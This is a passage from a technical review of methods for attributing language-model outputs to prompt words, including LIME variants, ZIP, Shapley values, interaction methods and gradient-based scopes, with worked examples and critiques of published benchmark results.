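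When a prompt is too long to run every mask, the analysis can be repeated with several random seeds. If the top word changes from seed to seed, the analysis needs more masked copies of the prompt. Changing the kernel width tests whether lightly and heavily shortened prompts produce the same ranking. When two words in a four-word prompt are compared, the copies missing just one of those two words and nothing else account for 96 percent of the comparison at a width of 0.1, 52 percent at the default of 0.25, and 30 percent at a very large width. If "the" leads only at large widths, its lead comes from fragments of one or two words, which are weak evidence of how the model treats the full instruction.

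The last check is how well the surrogate fits. A low R² can mean that the replies are random or that the words work in combination. Averaging the repeated replies to each prompt before fitting helps distinguish these causes. If R² then rises sharply, most of the misfit was noise, and more repetitions will improve the explanation. If it stays low, the effect of one word depends on which others are present, and a list of separate word weights won't describe the model well, however large the sample.

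## Replacing words instead of deleting them

Deleting a word can leave a broken fragment, so some methods replace the word instead. ZIP, the method from *Think or Step-by-Step?*, replaces one word at a time and counts how often the model's answer changes. *LIME-LLM* keeps LIME's regression but has a language model write new words into the gaps. Both give the model readable text, but the explanation depends on which replacement words are used.

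### How ZIP scores a word

ZIP replaces a word with a synonym, replaces it with a co-hyponym, or removes it. Co-hyponyms are words for different members of the same category, such as "green" and "blue", which are both colors.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues illustrate the procedure with "breath" in the instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". A synonym such as "inhalation" or a co-hyponym such as "sigh" could replace it. Deleting it leaves "Take a deep and work on this problem step-by-step".

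A similarity filter then drops edited prompts whose meaning is too far from the original's, and GPT-4 drops those that are ungrammatical or meaningless. "Take a deep and work on this problem" would probably fail the grammar check, so the score for "breath" would come only from replacements. After filtering, about nine edits per word remained on average.

Without the similarity filter, a replacement could turn the instruction into a different request, and a changed answer would be unsurprising. But a filter that is too strict keeps only edits that hardly alter the meaning, so a word can score low even though the model depends on its meaning.

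ZIP then attaches each surviving version of the instruction to every question in a test set and compares the model's answer with its answer under the original instruction. With N questions and K edits of word w, the score is

ZIP(w) = 100/(N × K) × Σₙ Σₖ [answer to question n under edit k ≠ answer under the original]

The bracket is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. Suppose eight edits of "breath" remain and there are 150 questions. That makes 1,200 comparisons, and if the answers differ in 96 of them, "breath" scores 8.

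The formula compares the model's answer to the edited prompt with its answer to the original prompt, not with the correct answer. LIME explains a single output, but the ZIP score is an average over a whole test set, so a word can have a low score and still decide the answer to a few of the questions.

This takes many queries. Nine edits for each of the ten words in the "breath" instruction, on 150 questions, require 13,500 runs of the model, plus 150 for the original instruction. But the work is easy to divide up, and anyone can inspect the full list of edits because it is the same for every question.

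Finally, a rank-sum test pools the scores for two words, sorts them, and checks whether one word has more of the high ranks than chance would explain. If each of the nine edits to one word changed more answers than any of the nine edits to another, the p-value would be about 0.00004. That figure assumes the edits are independent, but nine near-synonyms of the same word are not. A small p-value is therefore stronger evidence about these particular substitutes than about all the words that could have been used.

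### "Think" and "step-by-step" on real questions

Gohari Sadr and colleagues applied ZIP to seven widely used instructions, with 150 questions from each dataset. On mathematics, "step-by-step" generally scored highest. Its score with GPT-4o mini was 28.44 on AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, so the average edit changed about 43 of the 150 answers. On BIG-bench, a broad collection of reasoning and language tasks, "think" scored highest with only 3.80, or about six answers in 150. The more influential of the two also varied between models.

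It makes sense that an instruction to work in steps matters more for algebra, where a model that skips a step may get the wrong number. The BIG-bench result is harder to interpret because its sampling error is between 0.5 and 1.6 points, depending on how much the different edits change the answers to the same questions. A lead of about a point over another word would be weak evidence of a real difference.

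Some answers would also have changed without any edit. If a model chooses option B in 80 percent of its runs on a question and option C in the other 20 percent, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 32 percent of the time. The natural baseline is the score an unedited prompt gets when compared with itself on a second run. This baseline is very important for judging whether a score of 3.80 shows any effect, but less so for comparing two words in the same instruction, because the noise raises both scores by a similar amount.

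A changed answer isn't necessarily worse. Suppose an edit changes 42 answers. If 14 go from right to wrong, 14 from wrong to right, and 14 from one wrong option to another, accuracy doesn't change. The researchers found a case in which removing "step-by-step" improved accuracy. The phrase can therefore have a high ZIP score on a task where the user would be better off without it. A developer choosing an instruction should also look at the accuracy under each edit, which can be calculated without extra runs.

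The difficulty of a task limits how high the score can go. Two different answers to a question cannot both be correct, so the share of answers that change can be no larger than the share of errors before the edit plus the share of errors after it. At most 10 percent of answers can change if a model gets 95 percent right both times, compared with 80 percent if it gets 60 percent right both times. A low score on an easy dataset may only mean that the model gave few wrong answers before or after the edit, so it is risky to compare 28.44 on one dataset with 3.80 on another.

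The same arithmetic affects the paper's finding that word importance and accuracy are inversely related, with a correlation above 0.9 in magnitude. Gohari Sadr and colleagues interpret this to mean that prompts have the most effect where models struggle. But the limit on changed answers would push the correlation in this direction even if wording mattered no more on hard tasks than on easy ones. The correlation is also based on only three datasets. With three points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities will show a correlation of at least 0.9 in magnitude about 29 percent of the time.

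The researchers also asked people which words mattered, and the answers matched the word rankings for proprietary models more closely than those for open models. The proprietary models may respond to instructions more as people expect. Alternatively, the open models may have answered less consistently, which would add noise to their rankings and lower their agreement with any other ranking.

Like any method that changes one word at a time, ZIP can miss words that stand in for each other, which is a weakness for "Let's think step-by-step". "Let's think carefully" keeps the instruction to think, and "Let's proceed step-by-step" keeps the instruction to use steps. Both expressions may therefore get low scores even if the prompt must contain one of them to work. So two separate scores may not be enough to answer the question in the paper's original title, "think" or "step-by-step".

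### Filling the gaps with fluent text

LIME deletes several words at once, so it can detect some of this overlap. *LIME-LLM* is designed to keep that advantage without producing broken text. It explains classifiers and, like LIME, starts by drawing masks.

For each mask, the language model writes one new text. It must keep the unmasked words unchanged and replace the masked ones. If the text is "The movie was bad" and the mask covers "bad", ordinary LIME would give the classifier "The movie was". LIME-LLM might give it "The movie was dull" or "The movie was superb".

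The language model's choice of replacement word depends on the type of infill. A neutral infill should keep the classifier's original label, so "dull" would do. A boundary infill should push the text towards a different label, as "superb" does. Language models tend to choose a fluent near-synonym even when told to change the label, replacing "terrible" with "poor" instead of "great", so the instructions forbid synonyms for important masked words. The masks for boundary infills are partly random but favor words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, to give the language model more room to change the label.

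The classifier then scores the new texts, and the method fits a linear surrogate to the masks and scores, as LIME does. Only the sample weights differ from LIME's. Each weight is the average of two similarities between the new text and the original, one based on shared words and the other on meaning.

The procedure uses 20 texts, ten of each type, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes in a single reply. This is far fewer than LIME normally uses. For a post of 25 words, the surrogate has 25 word weights and an intercept, so 20 texts cannot determine them all. The penalty on large weights determines the rest, so the result depends more on which masks were drawn.

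*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) had already used a language model to write LIME's perturbed texts, but with more freedom. Its method can use words that aren't in the original text, and it uses the classifier to guide the writing until the examples cover every class. Covering every class matters because deleting words from "The movie was bad" is unlikely to produce a positive review, so ordinary LIME may have no examples of the other class. LLiMe also returns the edits that do most to change the classifier's decision, which are more informative to a user than a list of word weights.

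Free paraphrase changes many things at once. If a rewritten review drops "bad", becomes more formal and reverses its word order, the surrogate can't separate the effects of these changes on the score. LIME-LLM keeps the unmasked words exactly as they were to prevent this, but the problem can still occur because a mask often covers several words, which are all replaced at the same time.

Free paraphrase also took more time and computation in a comparison of the two methods. For 150 texts, LLiMe made 3,550 calls to a language model and took 11 hours, while LIME-LLM made 150 calls and took 58 minutes. LIME-LLM's calls were much longer, but it still used fewer than half as many tokens per text.

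### A baseline that scores below chance

*LIME-LLM* compares five methods on three kinds of text. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, HateXplain contains hateful and offensive posts, and CoLA contains sentences that break the rules of English. The researchers explained 50 texts from each, all of which a BERT classifier had labelled correctly. They then checked how well each method's ranking agreed with the words that people considered important. The scores are ROC-AUC, on which a random ranking gets 0.5:

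| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Partition SHAP estimates Shapley values by removing groups of words, and Integrated Gradients uses the classifier's internal gradients. LIME-LLM has the highest score on every task. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86 percent of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases, so its result on that dataset is particularly weak evidence. If the average leaves out these failures, it covers only seven posts.

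The paper attributes LIME's poor results to broken text. It argues that deleting a slur leaves nonsense, and that a sentence made ungrammatical by deletion gives no useful information to a classifier that judges grammar. But if deletion gave no useful signal, LIME would score about 0.5. Its score of 0.255 means that it usually ranked the important words below the unimportant ones, which requires a misleading signal. Partition SHAP also removes words, but it scored 0.544 on the same sentences.

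LIME-LLM's lead over Partition SHAP therefore better reflects what fluent text adds. That lead is 29 percent on SST-2, 20 percent on HateXplain and 10 percent on CoLA, compared with a lead over LIME of 34 to 135 percent. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, Partition SHAP did slightly better than LIME-LLM on SST-2, at 0.455 against 0.425. The second measure is more relevant to finding which word ranks first.

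The LIME baseline has another oddity. The paper says that it used LIME's default settings and gives the kernel width as 0.75, but the default for text is 25. The value 0.75 comes from LIME's version for tables, where it is multiplied by the square root of the number of columns. The formula that Mardaoui and Garreau give for the sample weights shows what each width would do to a ten-word sentence:

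| Kernel width in the code | One word deleted | Five words deleted | Nine words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (default for text) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.00000000007 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 75 | 0.998 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

If the researchers really set the width to 0.75, only the intact sentence would have any appreciable weight. The ridge penalty would then dominate the fit and shrink all the word weights to a few billionths or less, so they would appear as zeros when rounded. The order of the unrounded weights would still roughly follow the effect of deleting each word on its own, with some noise because random sampling deletes some words more often than others.

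The last row covers the possibility that 0.75 refers to the distance before the code multiplies it by 100. In that case, a sentence with nine of its ten words missing would count two-thirds as much as the original, and badly broken fragments would strongly influence the explanation. A third possibility is that the paper quotes the wrong default and the experiment used 25.

None of these settings clearly explains a score far below chance. Noise and rounding would move the scores towards 0.5. Heavily cut fragments could mislead LIME, but it isn't obvious why they would reverse its ranking on two tasks and leave it at chance on the third.

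A mistake about the class would fit the pattern better. LIME's package explains class 1 unless the user asks for another. Class 1 is usually "acceptable" in CoLA, but all 50 test sentences were unacceptable. In HateXplain it is usually "normal", the class that the researchers left out. Weights for the wrong class have the wrong sign, because a word that makes a sentence look unacceptable counts against "acceptable". SST-2 had equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, so half of the rankings would be correct and half reversed, for an average of about 0.5, which is close to LIME's score of 0.510.

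This is only a guess from the published scores, and confirming it would require the code. If it is right, reversing LIME's rankings would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. Until someone reruns the baseline, the experiment is poor evidence that deletion is worse than fluent replacement, though the comparison with Partition SHAP still gives LIME-LLM some support.

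The small size of the test limits even that support. The published margins of error for LIME's scores, 0.003 or less, come from repeated runs on the same texts, so they don't measure how much the scores would vary with a different set of 50 texts. With different texts, a gap such as 0.681 against 0.665 on SST-2 could easily disappear.

### How the choice of substitutes shapes the result

Replacing a word, unlike deleting it, requires choosing what to put in its place, and that choice can change the word's score even when the model's behavior stays the same. Suppose that replacing a word with a synonym changes 5 percent of a model's answers, replacing it with a related word changes 20 percent, and removing it changes 60 percent. With six synonyms, two related words and one removal, the word's ZIP score is 14.4. With two synonyms, six related words and one removal, it is 21.1. If the grammar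 filter rejects the removal from the first set, the score falls to 8.8.

Two words in the same instruction can easily get different mixtures of edits, because "problem" has many synonyms and "on" has almost none. A separate score for each type of edit would be more informative. Even the two kinds of replacement differ, since synonyms test whether the exact wording matters and related words test whether the particular choice matters.

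In LIME-LLM, the substitutes come from a language model, and that model's habits affect the explanation. The researchers repeated their experiment with two other models writing the infills:

| Model writing the infills | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.681 | 0.626 | 0.598 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.682 | 0.659 | 0.544 |

The classifier was the same each time, so a perfect method would have given the same explanations, but the scores varied by up to 0.11. That is about the same as LIME-LLM's lead over Partition SHAP on HateXplain. Every version beat LIME, and the paper calls the method robust for that reason, but LIME's scores were low, so this is not a demanding test. On CoLA, the version with Gemini only matched Partition SHAP.

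Asking for infills that change the label creates a deeper problem, because the choice of which words to mask can determine the surrogate's ranking. Suppose that, as intended, the classifier keeps its label on all ten neutral texts and changes it on all ten boundary texts. Suppose also that the mask covers "bad" in nine of the boundary texts and one of the neutral ones, and "movie" in five of each. The classifier then gives the original label to 90 percent of the texts that keep "bad" and 10 percent of those that lose it. For "movie", both figures are 50 percent. The surrogate will rank "bad" far above "movie", but only because the procedure masked "bad" mostly in the texts meant to change the label.

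In this extreme case, the ranking would come entirely from the earlier guess about which words were important. The classifier affects the explanation only when a replacement fails to change its label, for example when the label stays negative after "superb" has replaced "bad". A classifier that relied on the wrong word would produce more of these failures, but with only ten boundary texts there may be too few to override the guess.

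The new words can also affect the output. If a mask covers "the" and "bad", the language model might turn "The movie was bad" into "Superb movie was enjoyable". Both new words are positive, and the surrogate will attribute some of their effect to the position of "the", so the weight of "the" partly measures the effect of "superb".

Agreement with people is a poor way to detect these problems, because language models can already predict which words people tend to find important. While preparing their data, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label a text and mark the words that justified the label, without giving it any information about the BERT classifier. On a small set of film-review sentences, it found 77 percent of the words that people had marked, and people had also marked 58 percent of the words it chose. For ungrammatical sentences, the figures were 92 and 85 percent.

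The first pair of figures corresponds to a ROC-AUC of about 0.75 if people mark a third of the words in a film review, and the second to about 0.88 if they mark half the words in an ungrammatical sentence. LIME-LLM scored 0.681 and 0.598 respectively. The comparison is rough because the texts were different and the researchers had picked the prompt that worked best, but a language model that never queried the classifier seems to have matched human judgments better than a method designed to explain the classifier. A high score on this test is therefore evidence that an explanation is plausible, but very little evidence that it is faithful.

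It is also unclear how independent the human judgments were. The main text of *LIME-LLM* says that two people labelled the test sentences for SST-2 and CoLA, but an appendix says that they verified labels written by a language model. People who check suggested words may accept some they would not have chosen themselves. HateXplain came with its own human labels, so it is the cleanest of the three tests, and LIME-LLM beat every other method on it.

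A fairer test would use a classifier whose decisive words are known, preferably words that readers would not guess. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, which relied on "Posting" and "Host", is a good candidate. A language model asked to turn a post about atheism into one about Christianity would probably change the religious vocabulary and keep "Posting". If the classifier then kept its original label, the method might detect that the religious words had not decided it. But the method might never identify "Posting" as decisive if the masks rarely covered it.

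Nobody has yet shown how well LIME-LLM works on instructions to a chat model. The researchers tested only BERT classifiers on short texts, and a chat model's replies don't fall into a few fixed classes, so the method would have to change. In the prompt "Say the word green", a neutral infill for "word" is easy to write, since "Say the term green" still produces "Green". But a neutral infill for "green" has to be another word that makes the chat model reply "Green", and there may not be one. The language model writing the infills could do no better than a description, such as "Say the word for the color of grass", which changes the instruction rather than filling the gap. For a boundary infill, it could replace "green" with "blue" or "Say" with "Translate", and the ranking of "green" and "Say" would depend on which it replaced more often.

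## Methods for longer prompts and for words that act together

Single-word LIME works poorly when words act together or when the prompt is long. If "say" and "green" produce the output only as a pair, a separate weight for each word cannot represent that. If the prompt has hundreds of words, LIME needs thousands of queries, and most of the weights are close to zero. Some newer methods address one of these problems, and others avoid deleting words altogether.

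### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In a prompt, the players are the words and the payoff is the output score. Imagine starting from a blank prompt and putting the words back one at a time, each in its original position. A word earns the rise in the score at the moment it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average earnings over every possible order of arrival:

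φ(w) = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [score(S and w) − score(S)]

Here d is the number of words, and S runs over every set of words that doesn't include w.

Suppose a model replies "Green" exactly when the prompt contains both "say" and "green". If the prompt's words are added one at a time, the reply becomes "Green" when the second of these two is added, so that word gets the full credit of 1. Each is second in half of the possible orders, so both average 0.5, while "the" and "word" get exactly zero. LIME gives these unused words small negative weights instead, but both methods score "say" and "green" equally.

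If the model also answers "Green" with probability q when only "say" is missing, "green" gets (1 + q)/2 and "say" gets (1 − q)/2. The target word's score is higher by q, the same margin as with LIME.

A model can respond differently when a prompt loses one word than when it loses most of them, and LIME and Shapley values weight these cases differently. For a four-word prompt, LIME bases 52 percent of the comparison between two words on prompts that lack only one of them, and 8 percent on prompts of a single word. Shapley values give each kind of prompt a third of the weight. LIME's weighting therefore better suits someone who distrusts replies to fragments. GPT-4o mini answered "the term mirror" with "Reflection" and "mirror" with "Reflect", so "mirror" can score at most 0.33 higher than "repeat" under Shapley values, compared with 0.40 under LIME.

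Calculating Shapley values exactly requires all 16 versions of a four-word prompt, including the blank one, and more than a million versions of a 20-word prompt. *TokenSHAP* (Goldshmidt and Horovicz, 2024) estimates the values from a random sample of shortened prompts. It scores each prompt by how similar its reply is to the original reply, so the method works with models that return only text.

### Measuring what two words do together

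Shapley values also don't distinguish between words that are each enough to produce an output and words that the model needs together. If either "great" or "wonderful" is enough for the model to classify a review as positive, each word gets 0.5, but each would also get 0.5 if the model needed both. A user editing the prompt can delete one of the words without changing the output in the first case, but not in the second.

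An interaction score tells the two cases apart. For two words, with the rest of the prompt left in place, it is

score(both) − score(first only) − score(second only) + score(neither)

| Rule | LIME weight of each word | Shapley value of each word | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs both words | 0.64 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either word is enough | 0.36 | 0.5 | −1 |

Measuring the interaction between "say" and "green" takes four prompts: "Say the word green", "Say the word", "the word green" and "the word". If the first always produces "Green" and the others never do, the interaction is 1. If "the word green" also produces it 30 percent of the time, the interaction is 0.7. The calculation combines four noisy scores, so it needs more repetition than a single score. With ten runs of each prompt, the standard error of the interaction can reach 0.32.

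Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because a 100-word prompt has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that most of these combinations have no effect of their own. It rewrites the output score as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of words. For a model that needs "say" and "green" in a four-word prompt, only four of the 16 terms differ from zero. SPEX chooses its masks the way engineers design error-correcting codes, so it can work out from the model's replies which few terms matter without testing each one separately.

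Earlier interaction methods could handle about 20 units of text, while SPEX can handle about 1,000. On long inputs, it reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20 percent more faithfully than methods that score each unit separately, but it needs tens of thousands of queries. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal, Kang and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It fits a series of small decision trees to the model's replies and extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same words, and the trees find the smaller ones first. ProxySPEX was still about 20 percent more faithful than methods that score each unit separately.

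These methods aren't needed for "Say the word green", because all 16 prompts can be run. The interaction would show that "say" and "green" depend on each other, which is a better description than a tie, but not that "green" supplies the content of the reply.

### Starting with sentences

For a long prompt, finding the important sentences first usually takes less computation than scoring every word. MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores the sentences, then splits the highest-ranked ones into phrases or words and scores those.

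Suppose a prompt has 30 sentences of 15 words each. C-LIME usually uses ten copies per unit, so scoring all 450 words takes 4,500 queries. Scoring the 30 sentences first takes 300 queries, and then scoring the 45 words in the top three sentences takes another 450, for a total of 750.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding which sentences in a supplied document led a model to write a particular statement. The method keeps each sentence with probability one half and records the log-odds of the original response. It then fits a linear surrogate with a lasso penalty, which sets most of the weights to exactly zero. The penalty suits this problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it reduces the number of queries needed.

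The ContextCite paper tested the method by removing the top-ranked sentences and measuring how far the response's probability fell, and by checking how well the surrogate predicted the effect of new random deletions. Even with only 32 shortened contexts, ContextCite did better than single deletions, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. It needs the probability of the original response, so it doesn't work with a model that returns only text.

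The two methods differ most when a prompt repeats an instruction. If two of the 30 sentences tell the model to answer in French, deleting only one changes nothing. C-LIME usually deletes at most three units from each copy, so at most about two of its 300 copies will lack both sentences. ContextCite removes about half of the sentences from each copy, so around eight of its 32 copies will lack both. ContextCite is therefore much more likely to detect the instruction's effect, although its copies differ more from the user's prompt.

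Grouping words doesn't break the tie between "say" and "green". If "Say the word green" is one sentence in a long prompt, a sentence-level method can find that sentence, but when MExGen then divides it into words, "say" and "green" tie again.

Two other methods from 2024 mask one word or token at a time. In *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024) mask each word of a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's messages. They measure how masking the word changes a chosen property of the replies, such as length or reading level, and average the effect over many user messages. A system prompt of 200 words and 50 user messages takes 10,050 queries. They tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo by adding suffixes with predictable effects to several system prompts, and the importance scores largely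 agreed with the predictions.

*PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) masks one token at a time and adds up the token scores to score words, sentences or whole components of a prompt. This takes only one query per token plus one for the original prompt, but the sums can mislead. If deleting "say" and deleting "green" each lower the output score by the full point, the sentence containing them scores 2, although deleting the whole sentence can lower the output score by at most 1. MExGen avoids this double counting because it deletes each sentence as a unit.

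PromptExp can compare outputs by log-probability, by similarity of meaning or by shared tokens. The log-probability version has a flaw when a model returns only its most likely tokens. If an original output token is missing from the list, the published formula sets its log-probability to zero, which corresponds to a probability of 1. Suppose the output token "Green" has a probability of 0.99 for the full prompt and 0.90 without the word "the", and is missing from the list without the word "green". "The" then scores about 0.1 and "green" about −0.01, even though deleting "green" lowers the output's probability more.

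In a sentiment task on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, Dong and colleagues perturbed the top-ranked tokens and counted how often the label flipped. Similarity of meaning gave the best results. Participants in their user study found the explanations reasonable and accurate in more than 80 percent of cases. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model.

### Comparing a word with what could have stood there

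*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, from May 2026, hides a token without shortening the prompt. The method tries every token in the vocabulary in that position and computes the probability of the original response each time. It then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how plausible the substituted token is under the model, given the rest of the prompt. The hidden token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the original prompt to this average.

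The average in the formula includes the original token, weighted by its plausibility b, so the score cannot exceed log(1/b). A token that is easy to guess from the rest of the prompt therefore cannot score highly. If the model would have guessed "the" in "Enter the word tomato" with probability 0.9, "the" can score at most 0.11.

In "Say the word green", suppose the model gives "green" a probability of 0.002 and no other token in that position produces the reply "Green". "Green" then scores 6.2. If half of the plausible replacements for "say", weighted by probability, also lead to "Green", "say" scores 0.7. Even if none of them does, "green" still scores higher as long as the model gave it a lower probability than "say". This method could break the tie between the verb and the target word, but partly by giving less predictable words higher scores, so an unusual verb might outscore a predictable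 target word.

The method needs the full list of probabilities and a separate evaluation for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a four-token prompt takes about 400,000 evaluations. The researchers suggest that trying only the most likely replacements could reduce this number.

They tested eight small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts. Words that mark the format of a prompt, such as "Question" and "Sentence", often scored highly. On a Llama model, part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, meaning that other tokens would have made the model's muddled answer more likely. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" produced a clearer answer. Compared with LIME, single-token masking and three other methods, the new score was usually better or close, but the paper shows this only in graphs.

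Black-box models don't reveal these probabilities. Rauba and colleagues instead use GPT-4 to find synonyms for each word, then compare the replies to the original prompt with the replies to each altered version. Their published code draws 40 replies per prompt and converts them to embeddings. It then calculates the energy distance between the two groups of replies, which is large when replies differ more between the groups than within them. A permutation test shuffles replies between the groups to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

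With three synonyms per word, "Say the word green" would take 520 queries. Replacing "say" with "state" should leave the replies unchanged, while replacing "green" with "emerald" should change nearly all of them. The method would therefore pick out "green", for the same reason ZIP does, and wouldn't show that the model needs a verb.

Rauba and colleagues don't compare their method with LIME or other perturbation methods, because they regard the task as new. They do compare the word rankings of seven models, and find correlations from −0.07 to 0.44. They interpret this as evidence that the models are sensitive to different words, but noise could also explain it. In their medical example, none of the five top-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, and a ranking of such small effects could easily change on a second run of the same model.

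### Using the internals of open models

Anyone who can download a model's parameters can avoid most of these queries. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far the output can move when a token's embedding changes very slightly. It scores every token using one run of the model and one backward pass, which traces the effect of small changes from the output to the input. In one example, the run took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027.

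The method has three versions. Semantic Scope measures the effect on one chosen output token, Fisher Scope the effect on the whole distribution over next tokens, and Temperature Scope the effect on the model's confidence. The researchers removed the top-ranked tokens from passages and measured the fall in the correct word's log-probability. Across six models and two datasets, the best Scope significantly beat the best older gradient method in 10 of 12 comparisons. The gains were often small. On one Llama model, the log-probability fell by 1.32 with the best Scope and 1.28 with the best older method, compared with 0.26 when randomly chosen tokens were removed. The paper doesn't test LIME or any other perturbation method, so it provides no evidence that the Scopes are better than those methods.

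In an example prompt written like a system prompt, Semantic Scope traced the output "truthful" mainly to the instruction word "deceive", and "nice" mainly to "argue". The scores have no sign, so they show that the model was sensitive to "deceive" but not whether the word raised or lowered the probability of "truthful".

A gradient can be almost zero even when a larger change to the word would alter the output. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a measure of curvature, which is how the gradient changes. HETA combines this with how much masking the token shifts the output distribution, and multiplies the result by an estimate of how much information flows from the token to the output.

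The paper's main measure, Soft-NC, perturbs tokens according to their scores and checks how far the output distribution shifts. Higher is better. One of the baselines, ReAgent, replaces tokens with plausible alternatives and records the change in the output's probability:

| Model and dataset | ContextCite | ReAgent | HETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B, long-range word associations | 1.42 | 1.68 | 10.3 |
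| GPT-J 6B, biographies | 0.49 | 1.22 | 3.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, long-range word associations | 1.17 | 1.55 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, biographies | 0.85 | 1.15 | 3.70 |

HETA's gains are very large, but their size is doubtful until someone reproduces the results. ContextCite works on sentences, so a test of tokens puts it at a disadvantage. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. A second measure scales the total attribution to 1, then subtracts the attribution on irrelevant text from the attribution on relevant text. The result should never exceed 1, yet HETA scores up to 5.10. HETA's three main Soft-NC results for GPT-J average 7.8, but a later table gives an average of 9.78 for the same model and datasets. The paper has no test on short instructions.

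The most informative results on instruction words come from *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, in which Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why a model produced a wrong token instead of a specific right one. They measure the difference between the two tokens' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. They then use layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward through the network to divide this difference among the input tokens. The technique can handle very long inputs, including agent tasks that averaged 12,374 tokens.

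In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where " and" would have followed the rule. The instruction word "commas" should have counted against the comma, but the attribution showed no such effect. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the word clearly did count against it. Across the instruction-following failures, the most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to relevant tokens. On average, masking about two top-ranked tokens was enough to stop the model from making its error.

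The analysis covers only failures where a clear alternative token would have led the model to a correct response. About 55 of the 265 instruction-following failures (20.8 percent) met this condition. Tan and colleagues also found that many mathematical errors remained unexplained.

A contrast of this kind could break the tie in "Say the word green". Suppose the log-odds of "Green" over "Blue" are 10 for the full prompt, 8 without "say" and 0 without "green". Deleting "say" makes both colors less likely but lowers the log-odds by only 2, while deleting "green" lowers them by 10. Ordinary LIME can use the same log-odds as its output score if both probabilities are available. The explanation then shows why the model said "Green" and not another color, which is what most users want to know.

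### What each method needs for a four-word prompt

This table assumes that the model needs both "say" and "green". The results are what the formulas imply, since nobody has published a comparison of these methods on the prompt:

| Method | Access | Cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Replies | 16 queries | "say" and "green" tie |
| Interaction of one pair | Replies | 4 queries | "say" and "green" need each other |
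| MExGen with C-LIME | Replies or probabilities | 40 queries | "say" and "green" tie, apart from noise |
| ContextCite | Probability of the reply | 32 queries | One score for the whole sentence |
| Rauba and colleagues | Replies | 520 queries | "green" |
| *Probabilistic Attribution* | All probabilities | About 400,000 evaluations | "green", if it is harder to guess than "say" |
| Liu and colleagues | Parameters | One run and one backward pass | Unclear |
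| Pramanik and colleagues | Parameters | A masked run and extra backward passes per token | Unclear |
| Tan and colleagues | Parameters | One run and one backward pass | Probably "green", if the contrast is "Blue" |

For a short prompt and a text-only model, running all 16 versions is the best way to start, because the same replies can be used to calculate the Shapley values, the interactions and LIME's weights. Replacing words instead is better for a user who mainly wants to know which word determines the content. For a long document, ContextCite is a good first choice if the reply's probability is available, and MExGen if it isn't.

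### Why deletion tests favor deletion methods

Most of these papers judge an attribution by removing or weakening the tokens it ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes. This test is reasonable for shortening a prompt, but as a general test of faithfulness it favors methods that rank words by the effect of deleting them.

The bias is clearest when the test removes only one word. A method that deletes each word in turn has already made that measurement, so no other method can score higher, apart from noise. If the log-probability of "Green" falls further without "say" than without "green", an explanation that ranks "say" first scores higher than one that ranks "green" first, even if replacing "green" with "blue" reliably changes the reply to "Blue".

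Removing several words at once weakens this advantage but still emphasizes necessity. SPEX's measure has a similar bias because it scores an explanation by how well it predicts the replies to prompts with missing parts. Good scores on these tests are more impressive for gradient methods, which delete nothing when computing their rankings.

The results also depend on how the test removes a token. Liu and colleagues ran their evaluation twice, first replacing the embeddings of removed tokens with zeros and then with the embedding of a padding token, which normally fills unused space. These are the average falls in log-probability for two of the Gemma models, on passages with a missing last word and on translations from German:

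| Model and task | Replacement | Random tokens | Integrated Gradients | Fisher Scope | Temperature Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, last word | Zeros | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.67 | 1.66 |
| Gemma 3 1B, last word | Padding | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B, translation | Zeros | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B, translation | Padding | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

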